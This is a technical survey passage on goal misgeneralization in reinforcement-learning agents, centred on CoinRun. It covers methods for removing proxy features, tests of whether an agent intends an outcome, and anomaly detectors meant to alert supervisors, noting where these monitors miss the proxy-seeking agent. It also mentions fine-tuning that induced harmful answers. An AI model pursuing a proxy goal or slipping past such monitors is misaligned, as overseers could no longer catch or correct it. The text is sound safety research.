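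The ACE agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 shifted levels without reward, moving mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. By comparing these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, the algorithm produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. Armstrong and colleagues do not explain in detail how the algorithm did this, but they describe ACE as using diversification, a family of methods that train several models to fit the same data in different ways.

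A "prudent" version of the agent maximized the average of the two reward functions and got the coin in 65.42% of shifted levels. In another version, a person looked at one typical image for each function and picked the function whose image showed the right outcome. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on shifted levels with the chosen function as its reward, and got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels.

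These rates include coins that the agent hit by accident, so the baseline is again the crude policy of moving right, which got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues report a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, meaning that the margin over the crude policy grew from 3.63 to 16.20 percentage points. The coin rate itself grew by about a fifth. The final agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the rate doesn't show whether it died or ignored the coin when it missed. More convincingly, the ACE agent went back for the coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

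ACE shows that correcting the goal may require very little human input, in this case one choice between two images. But it needs the shifted levels from the start, so it could not have detected the proxy before the coin moved.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SHIFT, which corrected a classifier using only data in which the intended feature and the proxy always coincided. The classifier's task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The classifier was a linear layer trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model for which the researchers also had sparse autoencoders.

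1. Estimate how much each autoencoder feature affects the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the most influential ones. Marks and colleagues did this with a version of integrated gradients and kept 67 features.
2. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to the task. The researchers looked at the texts where the feature was most active and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language.
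3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same data, to recover some of the accuracy it may have lost.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column gives the percentage of cases where the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which should be about 50% if the classifier ignores gender. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

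| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier mostly predicted gender. SHIFT nearly eliminated its dependence on gender, and further training brought its accuracy close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. This happened even though the further training used the same one-sided data, and the classifier could have relearned to use gender through features that the researchers had left in. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing 55 features with the help of gender labels. Single units could not replace autoencoder features because the researchers could interpret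 almost none of them.

This success comes closest to what the CoinRun case requires, but the language model had an advantage. Before anyone trained the classifier, the model had learned from a wide range of text that included male nurses and female professors. It was therefore likely to develop separate features for gender and profession, and the one-sided data only determined how the classifier used them. A CoinRun agent learns its features from the same levels that leave its goal ambiguous, so it is more likely to merge them. Marks and colleagues also knew that gender was the proxy when they judged the features. Their method does not require this knowledge, but only a blind test could show how well it works without it.

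Later uses of the idea tend to make the proxy more explicit. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaces the human judge by automatically selecting the features that matter most for predicting gender on the balanced set, which requires gender labels. *Aligned Training* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders on a benchmark, derived from SHIFT, that measures how cleanly one can remove features already identified with a known proxy.

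*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies a similar approach to CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to make it rely less on backgrounds when classifying birds. The last four layers had 4,096 candidate components, too many for a person to inspect, so a language model rated each one from 1 to 5 on how strongly it related to "background" or "location". The researchers then removed every component that scored 3 or more. This automates the inspection, but the researchers still had to choose what to look for.

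### Blocking a feature during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned to use the proxy. Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, instead intervenes during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a language model to a task. The researchers find a direction in the model's activations that represents an unwanted concept and remove it during this training, so the model has to learn the task without relying on it.

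Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that this requires a label for the unwanted concept, which nobody may have thought of. They also object to removing the concept altogether, since the model may have good uses for it. Their alternative, GRASP, looks for the proxy in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. They fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and find the pair of directions, u for the output and v for the input, that accounts for most of the change in each weight matrix. Then they discard the result and fine-tune again from the original model, removing this component from every gradient g:

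g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

This leaves whatever the original model had along these directions and only prevents training from adding to it.

In one experiment, every training example combined insecure code with the manner of someone hiding malicious intent. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples made a 32-billion-parameter model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. GRASP removed all the harmful answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced harmful answers about fivefold.

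The method doesn't require anyone to label the proxy, but it does rely on assumptions about it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that u and v approximate the proxy's directions if the proxy pushes the weights the same way in every example, the intended task is varied, and the proxy's push is much stronger than the task's. They justify the last assumption by arguing that a model trained on broad data has learned that the proxy and the task don't normally go together, so the proxy surprises it. A CoinRun agent that starts from random weights hasn't learned this, so its largest weight changes might represent the wall, the coin or how to jump.

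In the linear model, holding the wall's weight at zero during training forces the coin to supply all 2 points, which is what the designers want. Holding the coin's weight at zero instead produces a critic that uses only the wall and fits the ordinary levels just as well. GRASP would block whichever cue dominated the first round of training. If that cue were the coin, blocking it would create the proxy that the designers wanted to avoid. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the directions and using knowledge of the task to decide whether to remove them.

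### Why a person must say which feature is intended

Suppose two teams train an agent on the same ordinary CoinRun levels, with the same rewards and the same random seed. One team wants an agent that collects coins. The other wants an agent that reaches the end wall, and this team uses the coin only to mark the spot. They get identical agents, but the wall is a proxy for the first team and the intended goal for the second. Any method that considers only the levels, the rewards and the weights must produce the same result for both teams, so it cannot identify the right feature to remove for both, even with a better autoencoder or more accurate attribution.

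The reward from training fits both reward functions equally well, so the information needed to choose between them has to come from someone who knows what the designers wanted. Armstrong and colleagues expect the agent will eventually be able to make this choice itself, but it would need another source of information about human intentions.

With SHIFT, the person does not necessarily have to guess the proxy in advance, only to recognize that a feature is irrelevant to the task once it appears on the list. This is easier for biographies than for CoinRun. Gender is plainly irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, but an agent pursuing the coin has good reason to look for the wall, because the coin is always next to it and the wall may be visible first. A designer who found a wall feature with a large effect on the actions would still have to work out whether the agent was using the wall to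 find the coin or heading for the wall regardless of the coin.

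## Telling pursuit of a proxy from loss of skill

An agent that misses the coin may be pursuing something else, or it may have lost the skill to pursue anything. Anyone studying the agent's internals needs to know which, because an agent that has only lost skill has no proxy goal to find. A person watching a video can usually tell the two apart, but looking purposeful is a weak criterion.

### Agents and devices

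In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to calculate the probability that a moving object is pursuing a goal, and Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition on it. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people predict some things from their mechanism and others from their purposes. We can predict a falling stone better from physics than by assuming it wants to reach the ground. For a network that plays Go, the mechanism is a long list of weights, while the assumption that it wants to win is short and predicts a good deal, even if the network only reacts to the current board.

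In this scheme, a device is a fixed rule that turns inputs into actions, and an agent is a system that picks the actions that best serve some reward function. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning everything the system observed and did in one run. Its probability under each description is

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over candidate reward functions R and the second over candidate devices d. In each, η is the weight that the analyst gives a candidate beforehand. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

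P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Langosco and colleagues speak of goal misgeneralization if the reward is low on shifted levels and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average.

The calculation allows for mistakes by having a simulated agent take one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, then averaging over all values of ε. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, an object took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. It still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule explained the route equally well. Objects that ran in circles or followed the walls counted as devices.

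### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20 × 20 grid. They used one candidate reward function for each accessible square and one for the marked goal, wherever it was. Each device could use only its last move and the kind of square directly ahead.

The researchers generated the trajectories for this test by rule instead of training networks. Trajectories for goal misgeneralization took the shortest path to where the goal used to be. Those for capability failure imitated a policy that had memorized one route but now started somewhere else. This policy moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the old route, which it then followed.

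| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust (reaches the goal anywhere) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The logarithms are natural, so the capability-failure row should give

P(agent) = 1 / (1 + e^(72−69)) = 1 / 21.1 ≈ 0.047

The paper reports 0.0674. Rounding accounts for the gap, since two numbers that round to 72 and 69 can differ by between 2 and 4, which allows probabilities from 0.12 down to 0.018.

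That row is also less decisive than it looks. Any particular sequence of 50 random moves in four directions has probability (1/4)⁵⁰, whose negative natural log is 69.3. Both descriptions therefore do about as badly as guessing, and the device description fits only slightly better. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for an object that moved at random for 100 steps, with a probability of agency of 0.08. A low probability of agency may mean that neither description fits.

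The criterion separates skilled behaviour from unskilled behaviour, but it rates the misgeneralizing trajectory and the robust one alike. To name the goal, one has to compare the candidate reward functions:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

After the shift, this comparison favours the old square over the marked goal. On ordinary levels the two are the same square, so the comparison cannot distinguish them.

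### Why the method does not scale

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful prior weights for the reward functions are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The choice of candidate goals can also determine whether an object is classed as an agent. Suppose an object moves right 20 times along an open corridor, and exactly one candidate goal lies at the end. By Orseau and colleagues' formulas, this run has a probability of 1/1,771 if the object is a device, because a single rule covers every step. If the object is an agent, the probability is 1/21 divided by the number of candidate goals. For this same run, the probability that the object is an agent is therefore 0.95 with 4 candidate goals and 0.17 with 400.

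"Move right" in an empty corridor is thus a borderline case. A real CoinRun run probably isn't, because a rule that lists when to jump over which monster takes much longer to state than the goal of moving right. But to calculate p(τ | R), the analyst needs to know how an agent pursuing R would play. Langosco and colleagues mention the option of training an agent on each candidate reward, but consider it intractable in practice. Their own training runs took about 30 GPU-hours each, so even 400 candidates would require about 12,000 GPU-hours, and nobody knows which 400 to choose.

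The CoinRun experiment used a simpler rule. An agent that died or got stuck counted as a capability failure, and one that reached the end without the coin counted as misgeneralization. The capability failure rate comes from levels in the training distribution and the misgeneralization rate from shifted levels, so the two rates are not shares of the same set of runs.

All of these criteria look only at behaviour. Two networks that produce the same trajectory get the same verdict, whatever goes on inside them.

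### Lost and mistaken perception

The best material on what a lapse of skill looks like inside the network comes from OpenAI's study of CoinRun. The team went through some of the agent's rare failures frame by frame, using value attributions to see which objects the network had detected.

In one failure, the agent was in mid-air when an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw. The network has no memory, so it had no information about the buzzsaw while it was hidden. The agent drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late. In another failure, the platform the agent was about to land on slipped below the edge of the screen, and the agent did not move far enough to reach it. In a third, with no object hidden, the agent pressed "down", apparently to delay a jump, and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The team picked these examples by hand and noted that bad luck often contributed,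 because the actor draws each action at random from its probabilities.

The network also sometimes detected objects that were not there. For example, it mistook a background shape for a coin and the agent for a buzzsaw. The frame with the false buzzsaw also contained a real one, but most of the drop in the value estimate came from the agent's image. These errors lasted no more than a frame.

When the same agent misgeneralized on a shifted level, by contrast, it still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, and its value estimate rose as it neared the end wall. The mistake lasted for most of the level, not just a frame, and the agent repeated it on other levels.

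The method that found the false coin would be poorly suited to finding this kind of mistake. The team searched for moments with an unusually high or low advantage, the weighted sum of surprises that PPO uses in training. Suppose that an agent stands at the end wall of a shifted level and the critic goes on estimating a value of 9.9, although there is no coin to collect. The surprise at each step is

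0.999 × 9.9 − 9.9 = −0.0099

and the weighted sum comes to about −0.19, or 2% of the full reward. The false coin changed the estimate by 3 points, the false buzzsaw by 9, and a death would wipe out nearly all of it. Because the discount factor makes waiting almost free, a coin that never arrives barely affects the advantage. An analyst would have to look for long runs of small disappointments instead of single large ones.

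### Candidate signs inside the network

These cases suggest four signs that an agent is pursuing a proxy and has not simply lost its skills. The evidence for each is thin.

| Candidate sign | Closest measurement so far |
|---|---|
| Obstacle features still work | Removing two hazard features from one agent made it fail more often, but on ordinary levels only |
| The value estimate peaks at the proxy | One shifted episode of OpenAI's agent; 950 images and the permeable wall with the agent of Langosco and colleagues |
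| The actor is confident | Help requests based on the internal state of CoinRun agents, which came only after mistakes |
| The goal feature has no effect on actions | None for the actor; in one agent, a visible coin made no significant difference to the critic |

Obstacle features that still worked on shifted levels would rule out a general breakdown of perception, but they would not be evidence of a proxy, since an agent that seeks coins needs them too. A feature can respond without affecting the agent's actions, so a good test would be to remove the buzzsaw feature and run the agent on shifted levels. If the removal increased deaths at buzzsaws about as much as it did on ordinary levels, the agent would still be relying on that feature on the shifted levels.

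For comparison, an analyst could use the CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues made fail by changing the contrast of its view. The analyst could record the network's features on frames with altered contrast and on frames with a misplaced coin. If the obstacle features stopped responding to obstacles in the first case but still responded in the second, the two kinds of failure would differ internally in at least one agent.

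A value estimate can peak at the wall for several reasons. On ordinary levels the estimate is correct, because the coin is at the wall. On shifted levels the critic is wrong, but the actor may be doing something else, as it was when it ran through the permeable wall. The network might also mistake the wall for a coin, in which case the coin feature would be active at the wall and the error would be in perception.

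Confidence is probably the weakest of the four. When the OpenAI team made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent often ran into them. A frame with an invisible buzzsaw is identical to a frame without one, so the actor must assign the same probabilities to both and can be just as confident when it is about to hit a buzzsaw. Low confidence also doesn't have to mean confusion. Three of the nine actions in OpenAI's version of the game do nothing, and an actor that spreads its probability over them looks uncertain without behaving any differently.

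The fourth sign comes closest to a definition of the problem, but it covers two different faults. The network may fail to detect a misplaced coin, or it may detect the coin but not use it. Only the second fits the usual picture of an agent that sees the coin and ignores it. Yet Langosco and colleagues count both as goal misgeneralization. Their opening example is an agent that might not recognize the coin in a new place and competently goes to the wrong position. Behaviour can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from lost skill without showing whether the network still detects the coin. Someone who wants to repair the agent needs to know which fault it has, because strengthening the effect of the coin feature achieves nothing if the feature never responds.

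In the OpenAI study, the team blinded agents to buzzsaws by disconnecting the buzzsaw feature. We would call that blindness a loss of skill. If training had disconnected the coin feature in the same way, the agent would run past coins, and we would say it had the wrong goal. The two faults are alike inside the network, so to tell them apart the analyst has to know from the rules of the game what each object is for.

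### Runs that fit both descriptions

Some runs are hard to classify even with these rules. In one, the standard agent of Armstrong and colleagues kept jumping against the right-hand wall. It had reached the end without the coin, so this is goal misgeneralization by the simpler rule, but the repeated jumping also makes the agent look stuck.

The agents-and-devices calculation would not settle the question, because the run to the wall looks goal-directed while the jumping looks like a fixed reaction, and the result could depend on how long the analyst lets the episode continue. The jumping may well be a skill in use. An agent that meets a wall in the middle of a level has to jump over it, and an actor that only moves right has no reason to treat the last wall differently. If so, the features that make the agent jump at walls mid-level should also drive the jumps at the end, which would be easy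 to check by removing those features.

In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, the wrong goal may have caused what looks like a loss of skill. The standard agent stayed on the left side of a level and did not approach a coin that had monsters near it. Under the simpler rule, this is a capability failure because the agent got stuck. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent was trying to get around the monsters and carry on to the right. Their own ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters could matter. On their reading, the monsters are a serious obstacle only to an agent that is trying to go past them. However, this explanation rests on one level, and nobody looked inside the network. An agent that had failed to detect a safe route would behave the same way. Removing the enemy feature might help here too. If the agent then set off to the right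 and ignored the coin, that would be good evidence for the explanation.

The Keys and Chests agent occasionally pursued its proxy goal and made a perceptual mistake at the same time. It went after the keys in its inventory, which is consistent with a proxy goal of collecting keys, but it could not collect them because it already had them. Classifying this failure as only a proxy goal or only a loss of skill would leave out part of what happened.

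### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* proposes a different criterion, based on why an agent acts. An agent intended an outcome if, had another action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome, the agent would have had no reason to prefer the action it took. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. Someone who burns down his garage for the insurance money, and destroys a neighbour's car in the process, would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect. Hitting the coin is likewise a side effect if the CoinRun agent just happens to hit it on its way.

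The behavioural version of the test needs no knowledge of the agent's utility function. Let Γ(M) be the policy that the agent adopts in environment M, and let M′ be the same environment with the outcome fixed at what the agent would have brought about. The agent intended the outcome if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′)

and if no smaller set of outcomes would have produced a change. The paper proves that this agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities, provided that the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only for a strictly higher utility.

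The test with a coin placed directly in front of the CoinRun agent applies this definition. The standard agent kept running to the end, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. The paper acknowledges that checking every smaller or larger set of outcomes is infeasible, so the test supports only the weaker conclusion that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for the agent to run to the end.

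However, placing a coin in front of the agent does not quite guarantee it the coin, because the agent still has to collect it. A stricter test would credit the agent with the coin at the start, let the level continue and check whether the agent still runs to the right. But the networks studied here have never encountered that situation, because collecting the coin always ended the level. Even an agent that does pursue the coin might keep moving right out of habit, and the theorem would not apply to it because it would not be responding optimally to the change.

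The permeable wall serves as an intention test for the other candidate goal, reaching the wall. The agent always kept going after it reached the wall, when that outcome was already secure, so by this criterion it did not intend to reach the wall either. "Further right" is harder to test because it has no final state that a researcher could guarantee. The test therefore rules out two candidate goals for the CoinRun agent but cannot confirm the one that fits best.

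A negative result doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing a proxy or has lost its skill. An agent that acts at random or is stuck in a corner also won't change its policy when someone guarantees the coin. Only a positive result for some other outcome shows that the agent pursues something.

Positive results can also mislead, because a test may change behavior for reasons other than the goal being tested for. In the paper's example, the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably revealed what the instructions were for or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm, though a naive reading of the test would imply that the model had intended to teach the user. Likewise, moving or removing a coin changes the image as well as the outcome, so an agent may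 change course merely because the image looks unfamiliar.

Still, the intention test requires only the intended goal, which the designers already know, while the agents-and-devices calculation requires a list of possible goals. The designers could apply the test before deployment by guaranteeing that the agent gets the coin and watching for a change in its behavior, even if they had never considered walls or moving right as possible goals. They would have to run the agent in an altered environment, because observing it on ordinary levels would not be enough.

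## Detecting the moment when coin and wall come apart

A monitor might catch an agent pursuing a proxy even if nobody identified the proxy before deployment. On ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin and the end wall come into view at almost the same time. On a shifted level, a coin may appear far from the end wall. If a monitor raised an alarm then, a supervisor could take over before the agent ran past the coin, even without knowing what the agent was pursuing.

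This is an anomaly detection problem. A monitor must decide whether a new example is unlike a collection of ordinary ones, with no abnormal examples to learn from. In CoinRun, it could examine the image or the agent's action probabilities or activations.

### Deep SVDD

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced a widely used method called Deep Support Vector Data Description, or Deep SVDD. It trains a separate network φ to map ordinary examples close to a fixed point m. In its simpler version, training minimizes

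(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − m‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

where x₁ to xₙ are the ordinary examples, W contains the weights of φ, and Wₗ is the part of W in layer l. The second term, with strength λ, penalizes large weights. After training, the anomaly score of a new example x is its squared distance from m:

s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − m‖²

The other version also learns the radius of a sphere around m and allows a chosen share of the ordinary examples to fall outside it.

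A network that ignored its input and always produced m would have a distance of zero on every example and detect nothing. Ruff and colleagues prove that this can be an optimal solution if training can also change m, or if the layers of φ have bias terms, which are constants added to their outputs. They therefore advise leaving out bias terms and fixing m in advance. Setting m to the average output of the untrained network worked well.

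These precautions don't ensure that φ responds to a misplaced coin. Suppose one part of φ computes c − w, the activation of a coin feature minus that of a wall feature. The two cancel on ordinary frames, so this part adds nothing to the distance there, but it would raise the score on a frame with a lone coin. A network without this part fits the ordinary frames equally well, and the penalty on large weights favours leaving it out. Deep SVDD may respond to a lone coin, but its training does not push it to do so.

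The score has no natural cut-off, so researchers usually set a threshold using the scores of ordinary examples. If they choose the 99th percentile, the monitor raises a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary frames. The percentile sets the rate of false alarms, but researchers can't tell from it how many real anomalies the monitor will catch.

### When the representation discards the coin

Let x be a frame with a misplaced coin, x′ the same frame with the coin painted out, and h the part of the agent's network that supplies the detector's input. For any score s,

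if h(x) = h(x′), then s(h(x)) = s(h(x′)).

Without the coin, the frame would be an ordinary view of the middle of a level. If the activations contain no information about the coin, the detector must therefore classify the frame with the lone coin as ordinary too, regardless of its method or amount of data.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a proof that training can cause this kind of loss. If a classifier's training images all come from one domain, such as medical scans, the features that mark the domain don't help tell the classes apart. According to the proof, the activations z contain no information about these features x_d after training, or I(x_d; z) = 0. The paper reports that a detector had a 53% false-positive rate on images of handwritten digits, at a threshold with a 95% true-positive rate.

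The coin's position beside the wall is similarly constant on ordinary CoinRun levels. However, the proof assumes that training compresses the network's input as far as the task allows. Real networks may not compress it that far, and the paper treats partial collapse separately. An agent may therefore retain some information about the coin even if the task doesn't require it.

Even an agent that represents the coin may give a detector little to work with, because coins and frames without a wall are both familiar. Only the combination is new. In an invented example, let c and w be 1 when the coin or the wall is visible and −1 when it is not. Suppose that each is visible in half the training frames and that their correlation ρ is 0.99. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard anomaly score that takes correlations into account, is then given by

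d² = (c² − 2ρcw + w²) / (1 − ρ²)

A frame with both objects or neither has d² = 2/(1 + ρ) ≈ 1, while a frame with only the coin has d² = 2/(1 − ρ) = 200. A score that ignored the correlation would be 2 for both kinds of frame. If the network had merged the coin and the wall into one unit that activates only when both are present, a lone coin would leave that unit inactive, as an ordinary mid-level frame does.

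### An agent that can ask for help

Trinh and colleagues tested several detectors on a CoinRun agent that could ask for help. They trained a "weak" agent with PPO on ordinary levels and an "expert" agent on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the weak agent on shifted levels, where a detector decided at each step whether to replace the weak agent's action with the expert's. Each experiment used 1,000 random seeds. The researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking for help. They did not subtract a penalty for requests from the reward, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications.

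Five of the detectors used the actor's output. They measured

- the probability of the most probable action
- the highest action score, before conversion to a probability
- the probability of the action that the agent actually drew
- the score of that action
- the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly.

The agent asked for help when a probability or score was too low, or when the entropy was too high. The thresholds were percentiles of these values on ordinary levels. A threshold that would have triggered requests on p% of ordinary steps also triggered them on very nearly p% of steps on shifted levels. So by these measures, the actor was hardly more uncertain overall on levels where it was pursuing the wrong goal, although a few extra requests near the coin might not show up in the total.

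The agent got the coin more often with any of the five signals than without help, and the differences between the signals were not significant. But it asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have realized at the wall that there was no coin to find.

Two simpler explanations don't require the network to register that the coin is missing. The first is that ordinary episodes end at the wall, so the actor never learned what to do if play continued there. The second is that several actions may be equally useless at that point. PPO often includes a small bonus for spreading probability over the actions (Langosco and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01), so training wouldn't favour one useless action over another.

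Asking for help at the wall is also a poor strategy. The expert took over for only one step at a time, so it might have moved the agent back towards the coin, only for the weak agent to run right again. Trinh and colleagues propose longer handovers for future work, mainly to avoid the overhead of switching back and forth.

They also trained Deep SVDD on observations from ordinary levels, using raw images in one version and activations from the agent's penultimate layer in another. The image version was barely better than the action signals, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. The activation version was clearly better. It made requests throughout the level instead of only at the end, but the researchers found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of a misplaced coin.

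The most informative comparison was with an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. This agent significantly outperformed the action signals and did about as well as the Deep SVDD detectors. The researchers suspect that random requests worked because many came early, while the expert could still steer the agent to the coin. If so, Deep SVDD may have outperformed the action signals because it spread requests over the level, which would have looked like successful anomaly detection without the random baseline.

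### Learning when to ask on shifted levels

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two more policies directly on shifted levels. At each step, the policies chose only whether to use the weak agent's action or the expert's. One policy received the image, and the other received the activations of the weak agent's penultimate layer. Neither would be a practical monitor, since training them requires having the shifted levels in advance.

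Both did far better than the other methods and better than the expert playing alone. The table shows how often they asked for help.

| Input | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's penultimate layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received images made requests consistently when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. So the images contained enough information to time requests well, even though Deep SVDD had made little use of it.

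The policy that received activations tended to hand control to the expert near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. This was a good strategy because many coins in the training levels were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin, which would explain why detectors based on that state failed.

### Whether the agent represents the coin

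The inference is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. PPO trained the help policy to earn reward, and a policy can earn reward without using all the information it receives. If asking for help near ledges works well, the policy may settle on that strategy even when the coin is detectable, and so learn a proxy of its own, as the CoinRun agent did.

The policy asked less than half as often when a coin was present, which is also hard to explain by ledges alone. If coins are often on ledges and the policy asks near ledges, we would expect it to ask more often when a coin is present. Perhaps the difficult ledges tend to come into view before the coin does, or perhaps the activations contain some trace of the coin and the policy asks less when that trace is present. The request rates are not enough to decide between these explanations, because the two groups of frames differ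 in scenery as well as in the coin.

The penultimate layer also may not contain everything the network detects, since an agent might detect the coin in an earlier layer and lose the information later. Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature in the third of five convolutional layers. Some of that information must have reached their agent's last shared layer, because the false coin raised the critic's estimate. But theirs was a different network. It proves that training on ordinary levels can produce a coin feature, though other CoinRun agents may not have one.

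The earlier comparisons with an invisible coin gave mixed results. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would, so the agent's activations probably contained some information about the coin. But Shah and colleagues found almost no difference. Neither experiment used the agent that Trinh and colleagues trained.

Training probably left a weak trace of the coin in the network, too small or too mixed with the scenery for a detector to pick out. Hermann and Lampinen could read colours and shapes even from image classifiers with random weights. The experiments of Trinh and colleagues support only the narrower claim that the penultimate layer did not encode the coin in a form that Deep SVDD or the help policy readily used.

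They report no direct probe for the coin, which would be a much better test. It could work as follows.

1. Take frames from the middle of ordinary levels and paint a coin into a copy of each. The two versions then have the same ledges, monsters and background.
2. Run both versions through the weak agent and through an untrained network of the same design, and record the activations of every layer.
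3. For each layer, train a probe to tell the versions apart, and test it on levels that it was not trained on. Try a small non-linear probe as well as a linear one.
4. Compare the action probabilities for the two versions.

If the probes did no better than chance at any layer, that would support the inference by Trinh and colleagues. If they succeeded in early layers but failed in the penultimate one, the network would be losing information about the coin between those layers, and a monitor should use an earlier layer. If they succeeded in the penultimate layer too, the problem would lie with the detector. Comparing these results with probes on the untrained network would show whether training had made the coin easier or harder to detect.

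The last step would show whether the agent responds to a coin in the middle of the level, which a successful probe would not show. But painted frames may look unfamiliar to the agent for reasons other than the coin, so painting in some other small object would be a sensible control.

### Later work on asking for help

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) extended the approach to 19 environments, including grid mazes, Procgen games and simulated robot tasks. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, compares 23 ways of deciding when an agent should yield control to an expert. CoinRun is one of the games, but the shift is from easy levels to hard ones, not to levels where the coin has moved. The benchmark therefore mainly tests lost skill, where one would expect an agent's uncertainty to be more useful.

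Even there, asking at random was surprisingly hard to beat. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Signals based on the action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but this was not a strong test of Deep SVDD because the researchers used a software library's default settings. In the main text, the agent asks for help when a state is far from the centre, but in the appendix it asks when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the code follows the appendix, the agent asked for help in the most ordinary situations.

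Danesh and colleagues also trained help policies directly on the test tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies given the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The researchers suggest that an agent trained only to act by itself doesn't acquire easily usable information about its own uncertainty. This agrees with the CoinRun result. However, the two studies share several researchers, and a help policy's reward is again only an indirect measure of what the features contain.

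One success was in Climber, a Procgen game about climbing platforms, where signals from the action scores did as well as the policies trained on the test levels. According to the researchers, the agent handled difficult but familiar obstacles itself and left unfamiliar gaps to the expert. This is the desired behavior when an agent lacks a skill, but a CoinRun agent running past a coin has the skills it needs to run right.

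### Faults that detectors find

Most research on anomaly detection for reinforcement learning concerns changes unlike a moved coin. *DEEDEE* (2025) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which alter the agent's observations, from semantic anomalies, which alter the environment's dynamics, such as its wind or gravity. A moved coin fits neither category well, because the image is accurate and the game works as before. Only the layout of the level has changed, so a detector could do well on both kinds of anomaly and still miss the moved coin.

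Existing results give some idea of which anomalies are hard to detect. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. Several detectors accurately identified corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime, but delayed observations and faults that depended on the agent's actions remained difficult, even when the researchers compared the scores with those from a fault-free run at the same time steps. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly reports that leading detectors failed on disturbances correlated over time.

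A delayed observation looks normal by itself and is wrong only given what the agent has just done. Similarly, a lone coin is unusual only because the wall is missing. This suggests that a moved coin is one of the harder cases to detect, although none of these faults involves an agent with a proxy goal.

One of the detectors that Mittag and colleagues tested, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, might at least catch the CoinRun agent at the end wall. It adds up small deviations until they become conspicuous:

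gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

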